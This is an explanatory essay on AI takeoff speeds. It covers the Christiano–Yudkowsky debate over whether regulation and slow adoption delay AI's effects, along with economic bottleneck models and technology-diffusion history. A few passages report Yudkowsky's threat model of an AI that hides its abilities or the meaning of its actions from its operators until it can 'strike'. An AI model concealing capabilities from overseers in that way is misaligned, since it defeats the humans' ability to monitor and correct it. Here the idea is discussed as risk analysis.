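# Could slow deployment keep AI from changing the world before superintelligence arrives?

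## The continuity argument and the reply from slow deployment

In the study of AI risk, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody knows how long a takeoff would last. What the world would look like by the end of it is a separate question. Weaker AI might already have transformed the economy and the armed forces, or superintelligence might arrive in a world much like today's.

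Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks AI will improve without a large jump, so weaker systems will transform the world before superintelligence exists and nobody will get a clear opportunity for decisive action. These weaker systems, called intermediate AI here, fall short of superintelligence but could transform economies or militaries if people used them fully. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, has several objections to this continuity argument. One of them, the friction reply, is that laws, slow institutions and reluctant buyers could hold back deployment and keep intermediate AI from transforming anything until late.

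### Christiano's case

Yudkowsky was already arguing about this in 2008, when he debated the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected an AI revolution spread over decades, like the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected it to take between a few hours and a few years. Scott Alexander recounts this history in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) and presents Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side, though only a relative gradualist, since Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

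Christiano made his case in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds". Reduced to premises, it runs as follows.

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because the worse version is easier to build and many people are trying.
2. The slightly worse AI would have nearly as large an effect, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great.
3. The gap between the two is probably a matter of years.
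4. Therefore superintelligence arrives in a world that weaker AI has already transformed.

The premise about the time gap between the slightly worse AI and superintelligence is easy to overlook. If the slightly worse AI came two days earlier, it could be as powerful as Christiano says and still change nothing before superintelligence arrived.

Christiano supports the premises with an argument about money, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated. Suppose a project can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could have raised half as much to train an AI that merely transforms the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime. The same argument applies to military power. If the final system would give its owner a decisive advantage, a rival could have spent less, earlier, to gain a fairly large advantage and used it to seize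 the owner's assets. The first really transformative system could therefore appear suddenly only if many greedy and frightened people passed up an obvious opportunity.

He also wanted a testable prediction, so he predicted that gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. GWP now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of a little under 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent.

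The four-year interval has to end before the one-year doubling starts. Otherwise almost any one-year doubling would pass the test, because output would also at least double over a four-year period that included it, unless the economy shrank over the other three years. An economy that grew by 10, 20, 25 and 30 percent in the four years before the one-year doubling would pass, because its output would have multiplied by about 2.1. Growth of 3 percent a year until the one-year doubling would not be enough, since four such years add less than 13 percent.

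Christiano calls the passing scenario a slow takeoff. The name can mislead, because he means that AI changes the world more before superintelligence arrives than it would in a fast takeoff.

The claim matters to anyone planning a pivotal act, a single decisive action by one actor that ends the period of greatest danger from AI. Such a plan assumes that one group has a tool nobody can match, while governments, armies and rival firms are roughly as they were before. Christiano remarked in 2018 that other people seemed to picture the world as it was that year, but with one actor about to gain a decisive advantage, whereas he pictured a world in which everything was already going crazy. In his picture, the group with the first superintelligence faces rivals whose own AI is only somewhat worse, and armies that have had such AI for a while, so a single action would decide much less.

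Alexander argues that in a fast takeoff, whoever reaches superintelligence first controls the process, and researchers must finish the safety work beforehand, without trial and error. The slower the takeoff one expects, the less sense it makes to perfect every technical detail in advance, and the more sense it makes to build the capacity to steer governments and companies.

### Yudkowsky's reply and the exchange that followed

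In September 2021 Yudkowsky typed a running commentary on the essay into a chat channel, and Christiano then joined him for about two hours of argument. Christiano had seen the deployment objection coming. His essay already granted that current AI is slow to deploy and held that powerful AI will be fast to deploy, with AI in between taking an intermediate length of time. Yudkowsky was answering this passage when he wrote that much of the delay, as he saw it, is "adoption lag and regulatory lag and bureaucratic sclerosis across companies and countries". (Adoption lag is the time between a system's becoming able to do a job and its wide use for that job.)

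His examples are all cases where a more capable tool would make little difference. He said scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, but then spend years getting permission to sell it. An AI that did the design in an hour would save 23 hours out of several years. Approval is the bottleneck, a step that limits total output however fast the other steps become. He also pointed out that countries wanting to double their GDP could open their borders and build houses, but much of that is illegal, and he expected AIs that build houses to be illegal too. Finally, he imagined a company whose technology is about to end the world and could also drive a car well. On their usual schedule, regulators would approve the car a few years after the world had ended.

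Whatever has happened in those trades since 2021, the examples make the mechanism plain. Deployment friction, in general, is anything other than lack of capability that delays or limits the use of an AI system, and it comes in at least four forms:

- Regulation, where the law forbids a use or makes it wait. The vaccine held up for years by the approval process is the standard case.
- Institutional inertia, where an organisation could act and doesn't. Yudkowsky's example was the rich countries during Covid, which did not scramble to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses.
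- Integration cost, where a new capability is worth little until people have built things around it. To speed up the whole economy, as *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* points out, firms might have to design and test new products and robots and then put up the factories and chip plants to make them.
- Slow adoption, where a product is legal, finished and on sale, and customers take their time. Christiano himself gave the example of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, which a great many programmers would each have to take up, however jumpy its abilities.

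In their live argument, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how much of the economy such frictions cover. Yudkowsky asked where there was room for a general AI revolution. He blamed the costs of aeroplanes and medical technology mainly on regulation, and said that building houses was illegal anyway. Christiano listed things that somebody, somewhere, is allowed to make: solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines, and "factories", a word that he said covers a thousand different things. He agreed that some jurisdictions might refuse to build, but thought it improbable that the whole world would. Yudkowsky replied that the whole developed world rejects open borders, and that regulators everywhere make the same mistakes with a precision that people could never achieve if they tried to coordinate.

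Open borders are a good example of a huge economic gain that nearly every rich country turns down. They are a weaker guide to AI, because opening borders does not threaten a country's neighbours, while a country full of automated factories could outproduce its neighbours and build more weapons than they can. Countries that hold out would then have a reason to follow out of fear. But Yudkowsky can be right about the GWP test even if some countries deploy AI quickly. A single willing country with a tenth of world output would have to grow elevenfold in four years to double GWP by itself. Refusal across most of the world economy would be enough to keep GWP from doubling in that time, even if the one country that went ahead became very dangerous.

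Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how the deployment lag changes as AI improves. Christiano thinks it shrinks gradually. Yudkowsky described an economy in which cleverness helps only when there is enough of it to get around the bureaucracy altogether. He said an improved version of e-gold, an early digital currency, would have been useless because e-gold was already illegal, so somebody had to invent Bitcoin. He mocked the idea that nanomachines designed a tenth as well would bypass a tenth as much bureaucracy. If he is right, intermediate AI will face the same delays as everything else until some system is strong enough to bypass them.

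Both men made concessions. Yudkowsky allowed that AI might work its way into enough separate industries to produce 10 percent growth in a year, and said that this would look much more like Christiano's forecast than his own. He also expected the money to come in coding tools and artificial companions, where regulators have the least control, a forecast that can now be checked against revenue figures. When Christiano predicted that AI would at some point double the speed of AI research, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if every step got faster except the journal editors'. Christiano said that he meant overall output with realistic bottlenecks included, and that he would have been wrong if a human gatekeeper ever became the main bottleneck. Although he is the leading defender of continuity, he also accepted that some kinds of friction could produce a sudden break. He thought a hard takeoff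 very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or cannot, for reasons unrelated to its capabilities, and then one day become willing.

### Smooth progress without smooth effects

The friction reply is compatible with the first premise, that AI capabilities improve continuously. It is an objection only to the claim that AI's effects on the world keep pace with those capabilities. The reply can therefore hold even if AI gets better by small steps every month, with a slightly worse system before every better one.

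Alexander draws roughly this distinction when he sorts Yudkowsky's objections into contingent and fundamental ones. The contingent ones include regulation and the possibility that an AI hides its abilities until it can act on them. Either could keep the visible effects of smooth improvement near zero until they all appear at once. Tom Davidson also uses the distinction in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*. He measures takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, whether or not any firm has installed it.

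Even without friction, smooth progress can fail Christiano's test. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't, and points out that the AI part may be too small to notice until it is nearly large enough to take over. The result can depend on how fast AI output grows. If the ordinary economy grows by 3 percent a year and AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the total begins when AI output has almost caught up with everything else. Over the four years before that, the total has grown about 2.2 times, so the test is met. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the total has grown only about 1.7 times, so the test fails. Growth is smooth in both cases, so a failed test would not by itself show that friction had held AI back or that AI had leapt ahead.

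Yudkowsky also denies that capability will grow continuously, and his arguments for this do not depend on regulators. The best known compares humans with chimpanzees, which he says have at least 95 percent of the relevant brain machinery but nowhere near 10 percent of the effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution was never selecting chimps for science or technology, whereas AI developers will select for usefulness all along and so won't miss a large available gain. Yudkowsky answers that the human case still proves something about the space of possible designs, because a small addition to a chimp's brain produced an enormous gain in generality, whatever evolution was selecting for. Alexander came away thinking that the analogy should not carry much weight, which seems fair, though it does show that such a jump is possible.

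Yudkowsky also makes an analogy to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons is *k* times as large as the one before. A single neutron therefore leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … neutrons in all. If *k* is 0.999, the total is 1/(1 − *k*), or 1,000, and the reaction dies out. Raising *k* by just 0.002, to 1.001, makes the total grow without limit. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI could cross a similar threshold. Christiano had argued in his essay that AI mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky doesn't dispute the order, but he questions the assumption that the gap would be five years rather than five days.

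He also argues that AI could become more capable without having more impact, even if bureaucracy didn't slow its deployment. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what its actions mean from its operators will do nothing, because it would get caught, while one that can hide everything will strike. Its operators have similar incentives, and he expects them to keep quiet about their system and wait if it is good enough to draw unwelcome attention but not good enough to save the world.

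Evidence about friction can therefore settle only part of the dispute. Even if factories and offices adopted every new model within a week, Christiano would still have to answer the objections about chimps and neutrons to reach his conclusion. And a decade of perfectly smooth benchmark scores would not weaken the friction reply.

### What the friction reply has to show

Slow deployment is common, but that alone does not show that superintelligence would arrive as one decisive tool in an otherwise unchanged world. To show that, the reply from slow deployment must meet three conditions, on timing, reach and kind.

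The timing condition is that the deployment lag is longer than the interval between intermediate AI and superintelligence. Davidson gave about a 10 percent chance, conditional on human-level AI arriving by 2100, to a takeoff of under three months on his measure. Almost any approval process in the world would outlast a three-month takeoff, but many would not outlast a ten-year one. Christiano's point that lags shrink as intermediate systems improve does not settle the matter, because what counts is whether the lag falls faster than the time remaining. Suppose one system arrives three years before superintelligence and needs five years to spread, a better one arrives a year before and needs two years, and a still better one arrives three months before and needs six months. The lag shrinks each time, but superintelligence still arrives before any of the systems has spread. If the lags were instead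 two years, six months and one month, all three systems would spread before superintelligence arrived.

Friction may also delay superintelligence, in which case it would have to hold back AI's effects for longer. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the thesis that AI is a "normal technology", describes such technologies as ones whose progress depends on lessons that people can learn only through actual use. If that holds for AI, slow adoption also slows invention, including progress toward superintelligence. Yudkowsky himself said that investment in AI grows rapidly mainly when AI can earn huge profits without effective prohibition, so frictions strong enough to prevent those profits should also reduce funding for research. He can answer that the fatal system may be an odd prototype, well outside the areas that attract most of the investment, as he thinks is possible. But that is one of his arguments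 about capability, so a friction reply that depends on it is no longer an independent argument.

Reach means that the frictions slow deployment everywhere it matters, including in armies and AI companies. A drug regulator has no say over what a general buys, and a general who fears a rival has a reason to hurry that a hospital does not. AI companies are an even harder case because of internal use, in which a company uses its own models in its own work before or without releasing them publicly. The company doesn't have to win over customers and needs little outside permission. Yudkowsky's 2021 sketch of runaway self-improvement starts with internal use. An AI inside DeepMind works on a dozen experiments, tentatively helping to build smaller AIs, until a later generation gets to work on itself. His scenario therefore needs friction to be strong outside the companies and weak inside them.

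Such a combination is possible, but its consequences depend on how many companies escape the frictions. If only one does, the result is close to the setting that a pivotal act requires. If several escape together, with models not far behind one another, there is no longer a clear opportunity for decisive action, even though daily life may look unchanged. If the frictions also apply inside the companies, takeoff slows down, at least until somebody changes their mind, as Christiano worried would happen.

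The condition on kind is that the things the continuity argument relied on must stay unchanged. For someone planning a pivotal act, these are who holds power, who else has comparable AI, and what governments are ready to do about it. GWP is only a rough proxy for them, and Yudkowsky told Christiano that caring about GDP felt alien to him. Power can shift without a change in output. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* offers European conquest as a precedent. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, but growth in world output didn't pick up much until around 1850. A commenter objected that growth was already abnormal by 1700, noting that the British population grew by 0.39 percent a year between 1500 and 1700, compared with 0.14 percent over the previous five centuries. The essay's author conceded that the case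 gave less support than he had thought.

The argument holds without the example, because conquest and economic growth need different things. Conquest can be quick, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. A political faction might need only one very capable AI that costs a million dollars a day to run, whereas automating most jobs requires AI cheaper than the workers it replaces. Or the great powers might fall into a cold war and keep their best AI research off the market. Output would then stay on its old trend and Christiano's prediction would be failing by his own test, but a group that had just built a superintelligence would still face several armed states with systems nearly as good.

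## Economic models of bottlenecks and adoption delay

World output is a rough proxy for power, but Christiano's prediction is about output, and economists have models of what makes it grow. In these models, a very capable AI can leave output almost unchanged for two reasons. The tasks it can't do may limit total output, even if every firm installs the AI on the first day. Or the AI may be able to do nearly everything, but hardly anyone uses it yet.

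### How a bottleneck works

Economists usually model bottlenecks with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. Suppose AI does some of the economy's tasks and people do the rest. Let *A* be the output of the automated tasks and *N* the output of the others, with both equal to 1 at the start, and let *s* be the share of spending that initially goes to the automated tasks. Total output is then

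*Y* = [(1 − *s*) × *N*^ρ + *s* × *A*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more output from one set of tasks makes up for less from another. At σ = 0, the two must be combined in fixed proportions, just as a factory that needs four wheels per car gains nothing from a fifth. Between 0 and 1, both sets are essential, though a surplus of one still helps a little. Above 1, enough output from one set can replace the other entirely.

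If σ is 0.5 and the automated tasks have a 20 percent share, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes *Y* = 1/(0.8/*N* + 0.2/*A*). If AI makes the automated tasks ten times as productive and nothing else changes, output is 1/(0.8 + 0.02), or 1.22, a gain of 22 percent. If AI makes them infinitely productive, output is 1/0.8, or 1.25, a gain of 25 percent. The arithmetic is the same as for a ten-hour job in which a machine speeds up two of the hours, since the job still takes at least eight hours however fast the machine gets.

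Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) derive the ceiling for other values in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* An infinite gain on the automated tasks multiplies output by [1/(1 − *s*)]^(σ/(1 − σ)), as long as the output of the other tasks stays the same. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) also consider the case where the workers and machines that used to do the automated tasks move to the remaining ones, which multiplies the ceiling by a further 1/(1 − *s*). The table gives output as a multiple of its starting level, using illustrative inputs.

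| Initial share of automated tasks | Tenfold gain, σ = 0.5 | Infinite gain, σ = 0.5 | Infinite gain, σ = 0.3 | Infinite gain, σ = 0.5, freed workers and machines move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 1.56 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2 | 1.35 | 4 |
| 80% | 3.57 | 5 | 1.99 | 25 |
| 95% | 6.90 | 20 | 3.61 | 400 |
| 99% | 9.17 | 100 | 7.20 | 10,000 |

When the automated share of the economy is small, making AI better at the tasks it already does barely raises output, and only automating new tasks helps. Output must double for Christiano's prediction to come true. At σ = 0.5, that takes infinite productivity on half of the economy, and at σ = 0.3, on about 80 percent of it. If all the freed workers and machines move to the remaining tasks, the required shares fall to 29 and 38 percent. But a laid-off programmer would need time to retrain as an electrician, and in many places would also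 need a licence, so the gains in the last column would take time even if AI spread instantly.

Infinite productivity is an exaggeration. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers at most, so human-level software would have added little to global labour without more chips.

### What the growth models conclude

Growth models mostly agree about the extremes. If people must always do some essential tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them. If machines can do everything, including research, growth usually explodes. Economists disagree about AI that falls between these extremes.

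In their 2019 chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones showed how automation could continue forever without growth speeding up. They start from the economist William Baumol's observation that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy because their products become cheap, while slowly improving services take up more of what people spend. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so the automated share climbs towards 100 percent. Growth still settles at a steady rate, and workers keep earning about two-thirds of all income even though they do fewer and fewer tasks.

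The result is very different if machines can do every task. A society can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers, but it can turn it into computers. Once AI can do any job, more output pays for more AI workers, which produce still more output. Erdil and Besiroglu find that most growth models predict explosive growth in this case, which they define as a year in which gross world product exceeds its previous peak by more than 30 percent.

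They get this result even in a model without technological progress. If the computing needed to replace one worker costs about $15,000, growth passes 30 percent once society invests about 20 percent of its output, a normal rate for a rich country. The $15,000 comes from an estimate of how much computation a human brain does. If the true figure is ten times higher, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 hardware prices. Overall, they think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI that can do most or all human work arrives this century.

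Aghion and colleagues also argue that even a superintelligence that improves itself without limit at cognitive work might raise output only modestly if physical tasks are essential. To raise output more, it would have to find ways to speed up progress in physical technology, and natural laws may limit that progress, as they limit the efficiency of power plants. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. The possibility of a physical bottleneck challenges Christiano's view, because a company could then build a superintelligence while factories and building sites went on much as before, even if no regulator got in the way.

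Jones and Tonetti estimate the gains from partial automation. Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2 percent at σ = 0.5, and by less at σ = 0.3, the value they prefer. They put all the cognitive work a remote worker could do at a third of GDP. Making that work infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3.

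Their best evidence for a low σ is the history of computing. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of income that American businesses pay for computing has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have bought so much more of it that the share rose.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, in a model where automation and research speed each other up. If machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent above trend. An earlier draft put the gain at 19 percent, and they warn in the current one that its numbers may change. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before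 2060 unless people must always do some of the work.

Their history of automation depends on a measurement that they call heroic. They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. They calculate from its answers that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers since 1950. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The slow scenario therefore depends heavily on the accuracy of ChatGPT's estimates.

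### Why the gains come late

Bottlenecks also affect when the gains arrive. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that automating the last tasks is worth far more than automating the first, because it removes the final constraints on everything else. Steady automation therefore produces slow growth at the start and very fast growth at the end.

The worked example shows roughly how late this can be. If σ stays at 0.5, automated tasks are infinitely productive, nobody changes jobs and growth has no other source, then output is inversely proportional to the share of tasks that people still do. If AI takes over one percentage point of tasks a year, the first doubling of output takes 50 years. Much later, output doubles in four years as AI goes from 92 to 96 percent of tasks, and then in a single year as AI goes from 98 to 99 percent. The four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling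 begins, so this economy passes Christiano's test, but people would notice little change for most of the century. Income follows almost the same curve in Jones and Tonetti's approximation of their fast scenario, so that scenario should pass too.

The example fails the test if automation is faster. If AI goes from performing 20 percent of tasks to 100 percent at an even pace over three years, output rises by half in the first year and doubles in the second, with no four-year doubling beforehand. The example passes only if that rise takes at least about four years. Davidson's median estimate for the same rise, in cognitive tasks alone, is about three years.

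A lower σ delays the gains further. In this example, if σ is below one-third, output never completes a four-year doubling before the one-year doubling starts, no matter how slowly automation proceeds. Bottlenecks can therefore cause the late and sudden change that Yudkowsky expects, even if no laws or reluctant customers slow AI down.

### Near-term forecasts and the dispute over regulation

Economists' forecasts for the next few years are far below any of this. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated that over the following decade AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. According to Jones and Tonetti, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points. Over ten years the two rates add about 1 and 7 percent to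 output, so neither would meet Christiano's test. But both estimates are from 2024, and in 2026 Jones and Tonetti included a scenario in which growth nears 10 percent by 2040.

Charles Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era but expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) explains that the large gains have to wait until machines do the vast majority of the essential tasks. He adds that the risks may come sooner. A process fails if even one essential task fails, so a bad actor with an AI that is superhuman at software could do great damage by hacking the financial system or a virology lab. Armed forces could exploit the same asymmetry, and GDP figures would give little warning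 of it.

AI researchers and chief executives expect huge effects within decades or even years. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes their disagreement with economists largely to the weight that economists give to bottlenecks, or weak links. Some critics accept Jones's general approach but think he assumes automation will be too slow. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) responds to a version of the Jones and Tonetti model whose fastest scenario reaches 13 percent growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then, because he thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones imagines.

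Regulation is the first of nine objections to explosive growth that Erdil and Besiroglu consider. Governments could restrict large training runs, require a person to supervise AI in courtrooms and hospitals, or use copyright law to limit training data. Erdil and Besiroglu think it "unlikely" (a probability of 10 to 33 percent on their scale) that such rules would block explosive growth. They compare AI to nuclear weapons rather than nuclear power, because a country that holds back would give up both wealth and military strength. They also cite England's attempt to keep Industrial Revolution technology to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machines. Smugglers took machines and blueprints abroad from the 1780s onwards, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s.

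These arguments weaken the friction reply less than they seem to. Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether regulation could hold growth near its historical rate for several decades, and they accept that it may delay AI's economic impact. If superintelligence is three years away, a ban that collapses after five years would not hold growth down for decades, but it would last until superintelligence arrives, which is long enough to support the friction reply.

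### How delay works

Even an AI that could do every task changes little while few people use it. New products often spread along an S-shaped curve, which economists model with the logistic function. Adoption is slow at first because few people have seen the product in use, speeds up as users influence others, and slows again when most potential users already have it. The share of users after *t* years is

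1/(1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))),

where *m* is the year in which adoption reaches half of potential users and *k* is the speed of adoption. Going from 10 to 90 percent takes about 4.4/*k* years.

On a logistic adoption curve, the ratio of users to non-users grows by a constant factor each year. Suppose half of potential users adopt by year 15 and the move from 10 to 90 percent takes 20 years. The ratio then rises from 1:9 to 9:1 in 20 years, so it triples every five years. It is 1:1 in year 15, so it was 1:3 in year 10, when 25 percent had adopted. In year 3 it was about 1:14, or 7 percent adoption. If superintelligence arrived in year 3, about 93 percent of potential users would not yet have adopted the earlier AI.

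If half of potential users adopt by year 3 instead, the curve must also be steeper. If the move from 10 to 90 percent still took 20 years, a third of potential users would have adopted on the day of release. Speeding up the whole curve fivefold, so that the move takes four years, avoids this.

Christiano expects the lag to shrink as AI improves, so adoption should speed up over time. The table compares two ways it might speed up with the two constant speeds. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI that could do most jobs.

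| Speed of adoption | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Half have adopted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow throughout | 7% | 10% | 25% | Year 15 |
| Starts slow, doubles every two years | 11% | 42% | Nearly 100% | Year 5.3 |
| Starts slow, doubles every year | 25% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Year 3.5 |
| Five times as fast throughout | 50% | 90% | Nearly 100% | Year 3 |

A shrinking adoption lag makes a large difference by year 10 but can make little difference by year 3. If the speed of adoption doubles every two years, half of users have adopted by early in year 6 instead of year 15, but the year-3 figure rises only from 7 to 11 percent. If adoption starts on the slow curve and superintelligence arrives after ten years, the speed has to roughly double over that period for half of users to have adopted by then. If it arrives after three years, the speed has to rise about fourteenfold.

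In Yudkowsky's view, the speed of adoption would instead stay low until an AI could bypass bureaucracy altogether, and then jump. If adoption follows the slow curve until year 3 and its speed then rises twentyfold, it goes from 7 to 90 percent in about 13 months. By then, the system that caused the jump might already be the superintelligence.

AI can have a large effect even at a low adoption rate if each adopter gains enough. Suppose 7 percent of firms adopt it, and these firms are of average size. If their output rises by 22 percent, as in the first bottleneck example, total output rises by about 1.5 percent. If their output instead grows fivefold, total output rises by 28 percent and the adopters produce about a quarter of it, provided they can get the materials and sell the goods. Their competitors would then have a strong reason to adopt AI quickly. So the more powerful intermediate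 AI is, the less reassuring a low adoption rate is.

The logistic curve also assumes that everyone eventually adopts. A law that permanently requires human supervision in hospitals is better modelled as a bottleneck, because some tasks never pass to AI. Erdil and Besiroglu treat unreliable AI the same way: if people have to check its work or make the key decisions, those tasks remain with people, however well the AI performs on tests.

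Delayed adoption can also slow the development of AI itself. Davidson's full report for the foundation Open Philanthropy simulates the takeoff from AI that can perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that can perform all of them. In his best-guess scenario, this takes about 12 years if human investment alone drives progress, and about 5 years if AI takes over a growing part of the work. Refusing to use AI would therefore add about seven years, provided the refusal held throughout. Much of that extra time would be lost if AI companies used their own models freely while everyone else waited, because the work that AI speeds up in this model includes research on software and chips.

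### Which values matter most

The models can show which parameters matter, but they cannot supply the values. The effect of bottlenecks depends on the share of tasks that AI can do, how fast that share rises, whether freed workers find other useful tasks, and σ. The effect of adoption delay depends on the initial speed of adoption, how strongly that speed responds to better AI, and the time left before superintelligence.

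The predicted gain in output from AI depends heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, based on estimates of how easily machines replace workers. Those estimates mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the true σ for tasks must be lower. Davidson's model, as Scott Alexander explains on his blog Astral Codex Ten, sets ρ at −0.5, which means a σ of about 0.67. If AI became infinitely productive at all cognitive work and that work made up a third of GDP, output would rise by less than a fifth with Jones and Tonetti's value and would more than double with Davidson's. All the estimates come from economies in which machines could do only part of the cognitive work.

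Other inputs have even less empirical support. Jones and Tonetti assume that workers get better at their tasks by 0.5 percent a year, a figure they say they chose "via introspection". Alexander changed the settings in Davidson's model and found it hard to avoid a sharp acceleration in AI research unless he used values that seem to conflict with what economists observe. But he also acknowledges that 100 million disembodied researchers might run into bottlenecks that no economy has ever had.

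Waiting for growth statistics may not help either. In their slow scenario, Jones and Tonetti compare a future in which machines eventually do everything with one in which people must always do 3 percent of the tasks. The two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, even though growth eventually explodes in the first and falls towards 0.5 percent in the second. The speed of adoption is easier to study, because economists have records of how long many earlier technologies took to spread.

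## How long earlier technologies took to spread, and whether AI differs

Over the past two centuries, most new technologies took decades to spread. If AI takes as long, intermediate AI will change little before a takeoff that lasts only a few years. But AI needs less new equipment than most earlier technologies did, and it may be able to help install itself.

### The electric motor

The best-known case of slow adoption is the electric motor. In 1900, about 20 years after the invention of the light bulb, only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. These figures come from the Stanford economist Paul David, and *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* (Faster, Please!) repeats them.

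In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) asked why measured productivity was growing so slowly while microelectronics, lasers and biotechnology were advancing so fast. He thought electricity had gone through the same phase. In a longer version of the paper, David (1989) remarked that people in 1900 might well have seen electric dynamos "everywhere but in the economic statistics".

The delay had a lot to do with the layout of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, so its owner arranged machines by how close they had to be to the engine, even if materials had to travel back and forth across the building. The first owners to buy electric equipment put it where the steam engine had been, and according to History News Network, productivity barely improved. The gains came once owners built factories on a single floor, put the machines in the order of the work, and gave each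 worker a small motor to start and stop at will. Workers now made more decisions, so they needed more training and different contracts.

By about 1920, electricity drove half of factory machinery. American manufacturing productivity accelerated sharply after the First World War, and David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute this to electrified factories, which needed less fixed capital and produced more per worker. The acceleration came about 40 years after the first power stations, a delay four times as long as a ten-year takeoff.

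Some of those 40 years went into building things that AI mostly doesn't need. Electricity needed power stations, cables and often a new building, whereas an office can use AI through the computers and internet connection it already has. But the office may still have to redesign its work. The IMF (2025) says that AI has added only modestly to productivity so far, and that getting its full benefit will take new kinds of organisation, as it did with steam, electricity and computing.

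Redesign also distorts the statistics. Measured productivity dips before it climbs, a pattern that the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year, and it assigns ten of them to reorganise the firm around a new technology. Output falls to 90 while the workforce stays the same, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The ten are producing a better way to run the firm, but national accounts mostly leave that out. If the reorganisation then raises output per worker by 20 percent and the ten return to their old jobs, output rises from 90 to 120. Measured productivity has then grown by about 33 percent, although the true gain is 20 percent.

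A disappointing productivity figure is therefore hard to interpret, because firms may be ignoring AI or may still be reorganising around it. The J-curve does little to support Christiano's forecast, because his test uses measured output, which stays low until the reorganisation is finished, and superintelligence could arrive before then.

### Two centuries of adoption lags

David's figures cover only the motor in one country. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, looked for a general pattern in 15 technologies across 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. They define an adoption lag as the time between a technology's invention and the year a country starts to use it. In the debate about takeoff, the term includes the time until use is widespread, so "arrival lag" is a clearer name for what they measured.

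Records often begin long after a technology reached a country, so Comin and Hobijn infer the starting year from the shape of the growth curve. Their equation for the logarithm of use includes a term proportional to ln(*t* − *T*), where *t* is the current year and *T* is the year of arrival. Its slope is proportional to 1/(*t* − *T*), so it is four times as steep five years after arrival as after 20. If merchant shipping is levelling off in the United States while still climbing steeply in Japan, Japan must have started later. By this method, steam and motor ships arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. Counted from the first American steamboat patent in 1788, the lags range from 25 to 171 years.

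Comin and Hobijn (2010) found an average lag of 47 years between a technology's invention and its adoption across all countries and technologies, or 45 in the published version. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, the lag shortened by 4.3 years for each decade later a technology was invented. This trend was about the same before and after 1950, so it began well before digital technology, and Comin and Hobijn point out that it cannot continue forever. In almost a third of cases, their method wrongly implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention, and they dropped those cases.

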